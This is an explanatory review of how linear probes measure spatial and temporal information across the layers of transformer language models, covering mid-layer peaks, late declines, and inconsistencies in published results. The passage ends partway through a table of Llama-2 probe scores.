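# Where spatial information is strongest inside transformer language models, and whether it fades before the output

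## What does a probe measure at each layer?

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text by passing the text through a stack of processing steps called layers. After each layer, the network holds a long list of numbers for each piece of text. To test whether these numbers contain spatial information, such as where a described object stands or where on Earth a named city lies, researchers usually use a probe, a small statistical model that predicts the position from the numbers. Fitting one probe per layer shows how prediction accuracy changes from the model's input to its output. Published results differ. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported that spatial information peaks in the intermediate layers and falls sharply toward the end, while *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark,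 2023) found that real-world coordinates become easier to predict over the first half of the layers and then stay roughly level.

### From text to next-token scores

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models that An and colleagues studied, has 151,643 regular tokens and 28 layers, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). For each token, the model looks up a vector (a list of 3,584 numbers) in a table called the embedding matrix. At this point the vector depends only on the token, so the word "left" gets the same numbers whichever objects the sentence describes and however they are arranged.

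Each layer then updates the vectors in two steps, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in full. The first step, attention, moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention head compares the token's vector with those of all tokens up to and including it, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and forms a weighted sum of transformed versions of those vectors. Because no token can draw on later ones, only the last token's vector can draw on the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. This makes the last token a natural place to attach a probe.

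The feed-forward block works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return to the original length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rough division of labour in which attention routes and combines information across tokens, while feed-forward blocks transform it and often retrieve stored facts.

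Neither step replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what was already there:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attention}_\ell + \text{FeedForward}_\ell$$

The hidden state $h_\ell$ of a token after layer $\ell$ is the token's embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. This running total is called the residual stream. Information in it persists by default, so a late fall in what a probe can read needs some explanation. But a later layer can cancel an earlier addition. If layer 10 adds 2 along some direction and layer 25 subtracts 2, nothing remains of that addition. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the case when it describes this structure as ensuring that information survives from layer to layer.

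After the last layer, number $L$, the model rescales the hidden state (layer normalisation, written LN), multiplies it by an unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get one score per vocabulary token, and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$$

Only the final hidden state at the last position enters this formula for the next token. A coordinate matters there only to the extent that it helps predict that token.

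### Positions as evidence of a world model

One of An and colleagues' test items places B to the left of A, C behind B, D behind C, and E to the right of D. E is therefore two steps directly behind A, although no sentence in the item gives that relation. A person would work it out by sketching a plan, on paper or mentally. A world model is a network's equivalent of that plan, an internal representation of the state of whatever the text describes, as opposed to the text's surface statistics. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) write a spatial world model as a list of objects with three coordinates each. In their example, a cat is at the origin and a bag is at (1, 2, 0.5).

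Researchers disagree about what a language model learns from text. Gurnee and Tegmark describe two hypotheses: the model learns a massive collection of correlations without a coherent picture of what generated them, or compressing so much text leads it to a compact picture of the underlying process. Correct answers don't settle which is right. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, observe that a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, and that it would not be helpful to call the table a model of the game. Often the concern is whether good performance will carry over to cases outside the test. Researchers therefore look inside the model, and positions are convenient to look for because the experimenter knows the correct values.

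Li and colleagues also offer a testable definition, in which a network contains a world model if some simple function of its internal state agrees with a simplified description of the world. In their example, the world is a living room, the description is a robot vacuum cleaner's place on the floor plan, and the test is whether a simple function, such as a weighted sum of the network's activations, gives that place. The function must be simple because a complicated enough one could locate the robot from the raw camera image by itself, and its success would tell us almost nothing about the network. Li and colleagues count a world model as learned only if the same kind of simple function fails on the raw input. This condition is stricter than it sounds, because statistics of which words occur together already contain some geography.

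### Fitting a probe at every layer

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed fitting a separate linear probe at each layer. It compares the probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in the network without changing it. The same procedure can be applied to a spatial variable in a language model.

1. Run many texts through the model, each with a known position, and save the hidden state after every layer at one chosen token, the readout token. Gurnee and Tegmark used the last token of a place name.
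2. For each layer separately, fit a regression that predicts the position from the hidden states of the training texts.
3. Apply the regression to held-out texts, which played no part in the fitting, and score its predictions.
4. Plot the score against the layer.

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the entries in the hidden state, with one set of weights per coordinate. Gurnee and Tegmark chose the weights by ridge regression:

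$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

The matrix $A$ has one row per text and one column per entry of the hidden state, $Y$ holds the true coordinates, $W$ holds the weights, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term is the total squared error. The second term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Gurnee and Tegmark tuned $\lambda$ by leaving out training items and checking how well a probe fitted to the rest predicted them.

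The penalty matters because hidden states have so many entries. An and colleagues had 2,000 training items per task and language, but a Qwen hidden state has 3,584 entries. With more weights than items, an unpenalised regression can usually reproduce its training answers exactly, even scrambled ones. Scoring the probe on held-out texts shows whether it has only memorised those answers.

Probe accuracy can improve with depth even in an untrained network. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to an untrained digit-recognition network, and the error on test images still dropped from 8% to 2% as the images passed through its random layers. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the usual safeguards. Researchers can fit the same probe to a randomised copy of the model, or to simpler word vectors, for comparison. They can also run a control task, in which they assign the labels at random so that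 only memorisation helps, and subtract the control score from the real one. The gap between the two scores tends to be large for linear probes and small for nonlinear ones, which is a major reason to use linear probes.

### The score and the depth axis

Most of the spatial studies report R², the share of a variable's variance that the probe's predictions explain on held-out data:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

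The true values are $y_i$, the predictions are $\hat{y}_i$, and $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the true values. Suppose four held-out objects stand at −3, −1, 1 and 3 on a left–right line. Their mean is 0, so the denominator is 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. Probes at two layers of an imaginary model make these predictions:

| True position | Prediction, layer 12 | Squared error | Prediction, layer 24 | Squared error |
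|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Sum | | 2 | | 13 |
| R² | | 1 − 2/20 = 0.90 | | 1 − 13/20 = 0.35 |

A probe that always predicted the mean, 0, would have an R² of 0. R² has no lower limit on held-out data, and a probe that swapped left and right every time but was otherwise correct would score −3.

The R² of 0.35 in the layer 24 column is close to the best score that An and colleagues obtained for relative positions in English with the instruction-tuned Qwen model (0.366). At an R² of 0.35, the typical error, measured as a root mean square, is still about 80% of what guessing the mean would give. At an R² of 0.90, it is about 32%.

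R² also depends on how spread out the test positions are. A root-mean-square error of one unit gives an R² of 0.80 for the four objects above, but only 0.20 if they are half as far apart. The heights of R² curves from different datasets are therefore a poor basis for comparison, and it is safer to compare their shapes.

Relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers, makes it possible to compare the shapes of layer-by-layer results across models of different sizes. An and colleagues' 0.366 came at layer 19 of a 28-layer model, a relative depth of 19/28, or 68%. If the count starts at zero, layer 19 is the twentieth layer and its relative depth is 71%. Because numbering conventions differ, a gap of a few percentage points between two studies means little.

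### Three shapes of curve

A curve with a mid-layer peak rises to a maximum before the final layers and then falls. The drop from the best layer to the last is its late decline. A plateau rises and then stays roughly level to the end. Other curves keep rising, and the classic example comes from Alain and Bengio's probes on ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. Probe error fell from 99% on the raw image to 88% after the third of the network's 16 residual blocks, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last, with almost no reversals.

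The ResNet-50 example is a poor guide to what a spatial curve should look like, because its probes predicted the same categories that the network was trained to output. That training directly pushes the last layer to make the categories separable by a weighted sum. Next-token training does not do the same for coordinates, so a spatial curve need not peak at the last layer, and a fall doesn't indicate a defective model.

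A small decline from the best layer to the last may also be noise. The best of 28 noisy scores will nearly always be higher than the last one, even when the true score is the same at every layer. A decline is informative when it is clearly larger than the scatter between neighbouring layers.

### Present, readable, used

Arguments about layer curves go wrong most easily over what a high or low score implies. In *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, a study of a benchmark for recognising the intentions of drones, Su and Zhang (2026) distinguish three easily confused properties. A variable is present in a representation if the two share information, so that knowing the representation changes the probabilities of the variable's values. It is readable, relative to a family of probes, if some probe in that family predicts it to within a chosen error; a linear probe does this with a weighted sum of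 the representation's components. The model uses the variable if setting it to different values changes the distribution of the model's outputs.

A hidden state can contain information about an object's position that a probe cannot use to predict its coordinate. Su and Zhang consider a representation that stores only the square of a variable. In spatial terms, it records how far an object is from the midline but not on which side. If left and right are equally likely, no probe can predict the coordinate better than the mean does. In milder cases, only linear probes fail. For example, suppose a hidden state has two entries, each +1 or −1 at random, and the object is on the right when they agree and on the left when they differ. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the entries, gets an R² of 0, while a probe that multiplies them gets 1.

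Alain and Bengio make the same point with a photograph of a lion. A printout of the image file's raw bytes contains at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture would let a person recognise the lion in time to run away. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) recounts that neuroscientists speak of "decoding from the retina". A strong enough decoder could identify objects from retinal signals, but nobody would conclude that the retina recognises objects.

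Together, the embeddings of all the tokens already contain all the information the model will ever have about a layout described in the prompt, because processing cannot add information about the input. The amount at a single readout token can still grow, because attention brings in information from other tokens. If the probe's score rises across layers, spatial information may be arriving at that token, changing into a form that a weighted sum can extract, or both. If the score falls, the information may have left that token, or it may still be there in a form that the probe cannot read.

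A probe can also recover a variable that the model does not use. Su and Zhang give the example of a representation with two independent entries, the variable of interest and something else, where the output depends only on the second. A probe recovers the variable perfectly, but changing it would not affect the output. Barez and colleagues consider probing a legitimate way to compare layers but not to show that the model relies on a variable, since a hidden state can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Belinkov attributes this gap between what a probe recovers and what the model uses to the probing procedure, in which researchers fit the probe on a different task after the model has been trained, without using the model's output. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed probe-identified information from language models and found that probe performance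 need not reflect how much the information mattered to the task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) takes this result as a starting point.

Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention, which is a change the experimenter makes to hidden states during a run, such as deleting the direction a probe found or swapping in a hidden state from a prompt with a different position. If the output shifts to match the new position, that is evidence that the model uses the information at that point. If the output stays the same, the model may not use the information there, or it may have another copy elsewhere.

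## Where is a position described in a prompt easiest to read?

When a model has to work out a position from a prompt, probes predict it best from layers about two thirds to four fifths of the way up the stack, according to An and colleagues. They tested three kinds of problem in three languages, but their published numbers contain errors, and on one of the tasks counting words like "left" and "right" might work as well as the probes. In other studies from 2025 and 2026, the best layer is anywhere from a sixth of the way up to the end. Much of the difference seems to depend on how plainly the prompt states the position and whether the model still needs it to choose the next token.

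### Three tasks with one-letter answers

An and colleagues generated all their problems with a program, so they knew every correct position. In the first task, which is about relations, each prompt lists facts about pairs of objects and asks where the last object is relative to the first, as in the earlier example with objects A to E. The program puts the first object at the origin and adds 3 to 10 others, each one step left, right, in front, behind, above or below an object that is already there. The probe has to predict the vector from the first object to the last. In the A-to-E example, this is (0, 2, 0), because each step "behind" adds 1 to the second coordinate.

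The second task is to track a heading. In the published example, someone facing north turns right, left, around and right again, and so faces east, north, south and finally west. The probe predicts the cosine and sine of the heading's angle, which are (−1, 0) for west. This avoids using the angle itself, which would put east (0°) much further from south (270°) than from north (90°).

In the third task, program execution, a point starts at (0, 0, 0) and goes through 2 to 10 operations, such as moves, reflections, rotations and scalings. The published example moves the point forward by 3 and right by 2, reflects it "across the z-axis", and moves it up by 1. The intended answer must be (2, 3, 1), so the reflection flips only the height, which is still zero at that stage. In ordinary geometry, reflecting a point across the z-axis flips the other two coordinates, which would give (−2, −3, 1),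 but that is not among the four options.

Every prompt ends with four lettered options and the words "The answer is". The model's next token counts as its answer, so it has no chance to write out its reasoning. For each task and language, An and colleagues used 2,000 items to fit the probes and 200 to test them. They generated the English, Chinese and Arabic versions separately but with the same random seeds, so the underlying positions match. They report results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the base model, trained only to predict text, and the instruction-tuned model, further trained to follow requests.

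### The best layers

The table gives the highest R² that An and colleagues report for two of the tasks, the layer where it occurred, and the share of questions the model answered correctly. Guessing would get 25% right. The percentage after each layer number is its depth relative to the model's total number of layers, which is 28 for Qwen and 32 for Llama.

| Model and language | Relations: R² | Best layer | Correct answers | Program: R² | Best layer | Correct answers |
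|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, English | 0.366 | 19 (68%) | 49% | 0.402 | 20 (71%) | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Chinese | 0.243 | 19 (68%) | 47.5% | 0.457 | 20 (71%) | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Arabic | 0.264 | 20 (71%) | 31% | 0.418 | 20 (71%) | 57.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, English | 0.382 | 25 (78%) | 4% | 0.394 | 26 (81%) | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Chinese | 0.254 | 22 (69%) | 0% | 0.347 | 24 (75%) | 0% |
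| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Arabic | 0.272 | 24 (75%) | 3.5% | 0.347 | 24 (75%) | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, English | 0.305 | 31 | 50% | 0.168 | 31 | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, Chinese | 0.207 | 31 | 39.5% | 0.156 | 31 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, Arabic | 0.172 | 31 | 39.5% | 0.156 | 31 | 47% |

In the two instruction-tuned models, these peaks lie at 68% to 81% of the depth, well past the middle, though An and colleagues describe them as being in "intermediate layers". Llama's peaks tend to come later than Qwen's, even as a share of total depth.

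At these R² values, the probes recover the position only roughly. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on English prompts, the root-mean-square error is 0.71 of a step per coordinate in the relations task and 2.8 units in program execution, where the coordinates are more spread out.

The table leaves out heading because R² is near zero for every model and language. The best layer is often layer 0, so there is no rise across the layers. Both Qwen models also answered the heading questions at chance level, with 23% to 28% correct. Given both results, the models probably did not keep track of the heading when they had to answer immediately.

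### Numbers that do not fit together

An and colleagues give two different peaks for the R² of program execution. In their text, the peak is about 0.25 around layer 16, but in their table it is 0.402 at layer 20 for the same model, and the caption of their plot also gives 0.40. The lower number may come from an earlier version of the experiment. The discrepancy also affects the depth of the peak, since layer 16 is only 57% of the way up the model and falls within layers 14 to 18, where their interventions had the strongest effect.

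An even bigger problem is that the best layer reported for the base Qwen model is layer 31, but Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers. Layer 31 is the last layer of a 32-layer model, such as Llama-3-8B, if the count starts at zero. An and colleagues write that they tested base versions of both model families, but they report no results for a Llama base model, so the rows labelled as base Qwen may belong to that model. If so, its probe scores were highest at the last layer in both tasks and all three languages, with no late decline. This would contradict their conclusion that spatial information consistently peaks in intermediate layers.

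They also conclude that instruction tuning strengthens spatial representations, but their only evidence is the comparison with those same doubtful rows. The models' answers do not support this conclusion particularly well either. In Chinese program execution, the instruction-tuned model has a higher best R² than the base model (0.457 against 0.156) but got fewer answers right (52.5% against 58%).

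For program execution, Llama has the same R², best layer, mean absolute error and root-mean-square error in Chinese as in Arabic. The base model's results also match across the two languages on all four measures. The underlying positions are the same in both languages, but the hidden states differ, so an exact match would be surprising even for one model. A copying error seems more likely than coincidence.

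Llama's score of 0% to 4% is too low to result from ignorance of the positions. The correct option is equally often A, B, C or D, so a model that always answered A would get about 25% right. Most likely, Llama's next token was usually something other than one of the four letters. However, An and colleagues describe choosing the most probable of the four letters, which should have prevented this. They also mention partial credit that could push program scores above 100%, which is hard to reconcile with a one-letter answer. Since Llama's probes do about as well as Qwen's, it may have had similar information about the positions and failed only at the answer format. We can't tell from the accuracy figures whether this happened, so we can't use them to judge whether better probe scores go with better answers.

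The evidence for the late decline is thin. An and colleagues show the full curve only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in English, and their appendix on full probing results refers back to the table of best layers. Llama's best layer, 26 out of 32, could reflect either a sharp fall afterwards or a plateau on which layer 26 scored slightly higher by chance, given the sampling error with 200 test items. They also don't state which token they used for the probes.

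### How far would counting words get?

An and colleagues designed their tasks to distinguish spatial computation from patterns in the wording, but they report no baseline that uses only the wording. For the relations task, one such baseline is a tally that subtracts the number of "left"s in the facts from the number of "right"s, and does the same for the other two pairs of opposites. In the A-to-E example, one "left" and one "right" cancel out and two "behind"s remain, so the tally gives the correct answer, two steps behind.

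The tally works there because all four facts lie on the chain that links A to E. In longer items, many facts are about other objects and only add noise. But the chains are short, because each new object attaches to a randomly chosen earlier one. If every earlier object is equally likely to be chosen, the chain from the first object to the last averages just over two links in items with three facts and about three links in items with ten.

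This makes it possible to estimate how well the tally would do. The last object's coordinate is the sum of the steps on the chain, while the tally adds up the steps in all the facts. The steps are independent, and each is as likely to go one way as the other. A regression that predicts the coordinate from the tally would therefore have an R² of

$$R^2_{\text{tally}} = \frac{\text{average number of facts on the chain}}{\text{average number of facts}} \approx \frac{2.8}{6.5} \approx 0.42$$

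The best probes on this task scored 0.366 for Qwen and 0.382 for Llama. A hidden state could produce these scores if it held only a slightly noisy count of the relation words, with no representation of where the objects are. The models might still do more than count. A single attention layer can average over all the relation words in a prompt, so a count could be available early, and a peak at layer 19 suggests that later layers add something. Testing this would require fitting the same regression to the word counts and checking whether the hidden states score higher.

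An and colleagues report that accuracy on the relations task goes up and down as the number of facts increases, and they suggest that the models switch to coarser heuristics for the hardest items. The short chains also offer a simpler explanation. Adding facts barely increases the number of links a solver has to combine, and with 200 test items spread over eight levels of difficulty, each level has only about 25, so swings of ten percentage points can easily happen by chance.

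### Relation words in a single sentence

Tehenan and colleagues found no decline in their tests of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a smaller model with 28 layers. Their spatial world model, the list of objects and coordinates mentioned earlier, covers only static arrangements. They require a language model with such a world model to represent relation words as vectors that behave like directions in space. The vectors for opposites such as "left" and "right" must equal each other times −1, and those for unrelated directions such as "left" and "above" must be at right angles. The vector for a combination such as "above and left" must be roughly the sum of the vectors for "above" and "left".

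The sentences have the form "The cup is above the table", with 61 household objects and six relations. Probes were trained to predict the relation from the hidden state at the last token before the full stop, then tested on objects left out of training. Linear probes reached an accuracy of 1.00 at layers 8, 16 and 24. Nonlinear probes did no better, with 1.00, 1.00 and 0.97 at the same layers.

This test is much easier than An and colleagues' relations task. The relation is a word in the sentence, one or two words before the readout token, and attention can copy information about it to that token in a single step. The probe only has to recognise which of six expressions occurred. In An and colleagues' task, no fact gives the last object's relation to the first, so the model has to combine at least two facts to work it out. Perfect accuracy also hides any peak across layers, because a classifier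 can be right every time even if the six relations are far apart in the hidden states at layer 8 and closer together at layer 24.

The angles between the relation directions are more informative because they can change. Tehenan and colleagues measured them between the full vectors and again after principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the few dimensions along which the vectors differ most. In the table, 0° means two directions are exact opposites. The researchers presumably reversed one vector of each pair before measuring, since exact opposites would otherwise be 180° apart.

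| Pair of opposites | Full vectors, layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | After PCA, layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above and below | 57.5° | 67.3° | 63.5° | 43.2° | 37.9° | 12.1° |
| Left and right | 34.6° | 15.1° | 15.4° | 2.5° | 2.1° | 4.6° |
| In front and behind | 83.0° | 85.8° | 83.5° | 28.7° | 17.2° | 5.8° |

Tehenan and colleagues conclude that the spatial structure improves in deeper layers. After PCA, this is true for two of the three pairs, and left and right are close to exact opposites throughout. In the full vectors, only left and right improve, and they stop improving after layer 16. Above and below are slightly further from being opposites at layer 24 than at layer 8. In front and behind stay close to 90° apart, which is roughly the angle between two random directions in a 3,072-dimensional space. The arrangement of opposites therefore exists in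 a small part of the hidden state, and most of what distinguishes these words from each other is unrelated to opposition.

Combinations follow the same pattern. At layer 24, the sum of "above" and "right" is 67° away from the direction for the diagonal "above and right", but only 7° away after PCA. For twelve such combinations in three dimensions, the average angle between the full vectors grows from about 65° at layer 16 to 70° at layer 24, but stays at about 20° after PCA. By this measure, the structure gets slightly worse with depth or stays the same.

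Another of their tests comes closer to measuring position. They projected the hidden states of the objects themselves onto a plane formed by the relation directions and clustered the resulting points. Labeling each cluster with its most common relation gives the correct relation for 77.5% of the objects. They report this only for layer 24, so it doesn't show how the result changes across layers.

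Probe accuracy could fall after layer 24, which is 86% of the way up the model. Tehenan and colleagues left out the last four layers, and even their heatmap of probe accuracy "across all layers" ends at layer 24. An and colleagues describe the sharp decline in their Qwen curve as happening in the final layers.

The paper has some evidence from the last layer of a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers. Between layer 8 and layer 16, the angle for above and below stays at 50°, while the angle for left and right shrinks from 44° to 33°. This is evidence against a late collapse, at least for relation words. But a plot for the same model has labels for layers 10 and 20, and the model has no layer 20, so it is uncertain which layers were measured. In the paper's third model, Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, the angle between the full vectors for above and below instead grows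 from 60° at layer 16 to 78° at layer 20.

### When the prompt states the position

Prompts that spell out a position produce much earlier peaks. *From Text to Space* (Martorell, 2025) had Llama-3.1-8B steer an agent to a goal on a 5×5 grid, described in six formats. Two gave coordinates, two drew the grid with symbols or words, and two used prose. For each of the 32 layers, a linear regression predicted which squares the agent and the goal were on. With coordinates and prose, R² peaked around layer 5, or 16% of the way through the model, then dipped and recovered a little in the final layers. With drawn grids, it peaked around layer 10 and then fell steadily.

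These probes probably relied more on the text of the prompt than on a representation of position. Martorell averaged the hidden states of all the input tokens, including the ones that spell out the agent's coordinates, so a regression could succeed by picking up the characters. That would explain why probes trained on one format for describing positions did no better on the others than probes trained on shuffled positions, even at the last layer. The regressions were also badly overfitted. Each hidden state has 4,096 entries, there were at most 500 grid states per format, and R² on the training data was always exactly 1.0.

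A different analysis in the same study gives a later location for format-independent information. Martorell looked for single entries of the hidden state that correlated with the agent's position in all six formats. The 448 entries that tracked its horizontal coordinate were mostly in intermediate and deep layers, and the 373 that indicated whether it was at the edge of the grid were mostly in layers 8 to 18. But the 258 entries for the vertical coordinate were concentrated near the input, so the model may not represent position at a single depth.

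Studies of vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, also find that a position contained in the input is easiest to read in early layers. The language model receives an image as a grid of tokens. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used a linear classifier at each layer to predict each image token's place in the grid. Accuracy started low, rose quickly, and peaked in the first half of the layers, around layer 12 in LLaVA-7B, layer 13 in LLaVA-13B and layer 7 in InternVL3.5-8B.

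*Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) instead used probes to test whether the last token contains the spatial relation shown in an image. In every model, accuracy was above 92% at layer 0 and stayed high in later layers. With blank images it stayed below 21%, so the probes were not relying on the wording of the question. As with relation words in single sentences, a relation directly available in the input reaches the token being probed almost immediately, so accuracy hardly rises across layers.

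### When the model has to compute the position

*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) used problems more like those of An and colleagues. Each prompt describes a viewer in a room who makes two to five turns, each to the left or right by a multiple of 90°, and sees an object after each turn. After the last turn, the model has to name the object now in view, or answer "unknown" if the viewer has not faced that way before. The probes read the hidden state at the end of each turn instruction, before the prompt names the next object.

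Linear probes identified the direction and angle of the latest turn with more than 99% accuracy in most layers. The viewer's heading was much harder to identify. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, accuracy for heading rose up to layer 20, then fell through layer 28, the last layer. Layer 20 was also the best layer for program execution in Qwen2.5-7B, which shares the same architecture. This is the best independent support for the mid-layer peak that An and colleagues describe.

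The rise also indicates computation within the model. Turning right by 90° and turning left by 270° lead to the same heading, while turning left by 90° and turning right by 270° lead to the opposite one. A weighted sum cannot separate these two pairs, just as it could not separate entries that agree from entries that differ, so the model must have combined direction and angle first. But it need not have tracked several turns, because more than a quarter of the turns in the dataset are first turns, after which the heading depends on that turn alone.

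Yang and colleagues found some information about heading, while An and colleagues found practically none. This may be because the sequences Yang's team used had at most five turns instead of ten, and the team took readings after every turn, including the easy first ones. Images in the training data may also help, since the vision-language models generally did better than the text-only models, both in the probes and in their answers. None of these explanations has been tested directly. When Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with nonlinear probes, accuracy was higher but still rose up to layer 20 and fell afterwards.

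Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found that a map of a grid was easiest to read at a similar depth. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text drawing of a grid with walls, one token per square, and let it move towards a goal one step at a time. They tested layers 7, 15 and 23 of the model's 24 layers. If the numbering starts at zero, these are one third of the way up, two thirds of the way up, and the last layer. Probes that reconstructed the map did best at layer 15, though with only three layers tested, the true peak could be some distance from there. They did worse at layer 23.

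The prompt in this experiment shows the whole grid, yet the peak comes much later than Martorell found for his drawn grids. He averaged over all the input tokens, including those of the drawing itself, which biases the result towards early layers. Arghal and colleagues also found that the hidden states contained more information about the layout and later moves before the model wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards. Information about the layout can therefore fade across tokens as well as across layers.

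### When the next word depends on the position

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a map in Llama-3.1-8B that stays clear up to the last layer. They placed ordinary words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a square grid, then gave the model the words along a random walk, where each word is a neighbour of the one before. They did not mention the grid in the prompt. After enough steps, the model mostly predicted neighbours of the current word.

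Park and colleagues looked for the grid inside the model by averaging each word's hidden states over its recent occurrences and plotting the averages along the first two PCA dimensions. When the walk was long enough, the words formed a recognisable grid, which became clearer in deeper layers. In a related experiment with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were still close together at layer 6, as their usual meanings would suggest, but were on opposite sides of the ring by layer 26 of 32. For four other models, including Gemma-2-9B, the published plots of the grid come from the last layer.

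They also added up the squared distances between the hidden states of neighbouring words. This total fell as the walk got longer and reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions improved, which is numerical evidence for the grid seen in the plots.

These results are not directly comparable with a probe's R². PCA shows whatever accounts for most of the variation between the hidden states, so a clearer picture at layer 26 means that the grid accounts for more of the variation there. A regression might have found the grid just as easily at layer 10, where other differences between the words could have hidden it in the PCA picture. On a similar task, *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) instead measured how straight a path the hidden states follow from one token to the next. Longer prompts straightened the path mainly in layers 15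 to 25, which the study describes as the middle layers.

Still, the grid is plainly visible in the last layer, so language models don't always discard spatial structure before the output. The difference is plausibly due to the task. To continue the random walk, the model has to give high scores to the current word's neighbours, so the next token depends directly on the layout of the grid. The models that An and colleagues tested only had to produce the letter of an option, and once a model has determined that letter, it no longer needs the coordinates.

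## Do real-world coordinates and dates also fade before the output?

In published results, real-world coordinates and dates mostly do not fade before the output. When a language model reads a name such as "Fenway Park", a probe can predict the place's coordinates about as well from layers three quarters of the way through the model as from layers just past the middle. The same is true of dates, such as the year a historical figure died. Few researchers have published scores for the last few layers, but those who have found no sign of a collapse. The task is also different here because the prompt doesn't include Fenway Park's location, so the model has to supply it from what it learned in training.

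### City coordinates in small models

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) tested five small language models on 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants. Four were versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by filling in missing words, and the fifth was GPT-2, which predicts the next word. Each city name appeared in short sentences like "She moved to Rome", and probes predicted the city's latitude and longitude. The predictions were off by 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres on average, which is accurate enough to get the continent roughly right but not much more.

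Liétard and colleagues also shuffled the coordinates among the cities, refitted the probes, and calculated how much of the resulting error disappeared with the true coordinates:

$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error with true coordinates}}{\text{error with shuffled coordinates}}$$

With a linear probe, the reduction ranged from 36% for GPT-2 to 56% for the larger BERT model. Word2Vec, which gives each word one fixed vector and has no layers, reached 50%.

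Liétard et al. concluded that language models encode only limited geographic information. Gurnee and Tegmark later attributed this result to model size. The largest model Liétard et al. studied had 345 million parameters, about 200 times fewer than the largest one Gurnee and Tegmark tested, though their paper gives the ratio as 500.

The 2021 results can't show whether coordinates fade before the output, because Liétard and colleagues averaged the hidden states of the last four layers. They would have missed a peak in earlier layers. GPT-2, the only next-word predictor of the five models, had the lowest error reduction in three of the four coordinate tests. A decline in the late layers could explain that result, but so could differences in size, architecture or training text.

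### Six datasets of places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark used larger models and many more names. Their world dataset contains cities, lakes, buildings and other places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. The United States dataset adds counties, zip codes and colleges. The New York City dataset comes from the city government's list of schools, churches, stations and public housing.

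Three more datasets cover time. The first pairs historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000 with their years of death. The second pairs songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 with their release dates, and the third pairs *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020 with their publication dates.

Gurnee and Tegmark ran every name through three Llama-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and six smaller Pythia models. They saved the hidden state at the last token of the name after each layer and fitted a linear probe for each layer. For both places and dates, R² rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then reached a plateau. R² was higher for larger models, and much higher for Llama-2 than for Pythia. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that this gap comes from the amount of training text, since Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

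The table gives R² for the Llama-2 models at 60% of their depth. The first number in each cell is for a linear probe, and the second is for a nonlinear one, a small neural network with 256 hidden units.

| Dataset | Names | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 / 0.897 | 0.896 / 0.916 | 0.911 / 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 / 0.819 | 0.825 / 0.824 | 0.864 / 0.869 |
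| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 / 0.204 | 0.237 / 0.230 | 0.359 / 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 / 0.775 | 0.804 / 0.818 | 0.835 / 0.839 |
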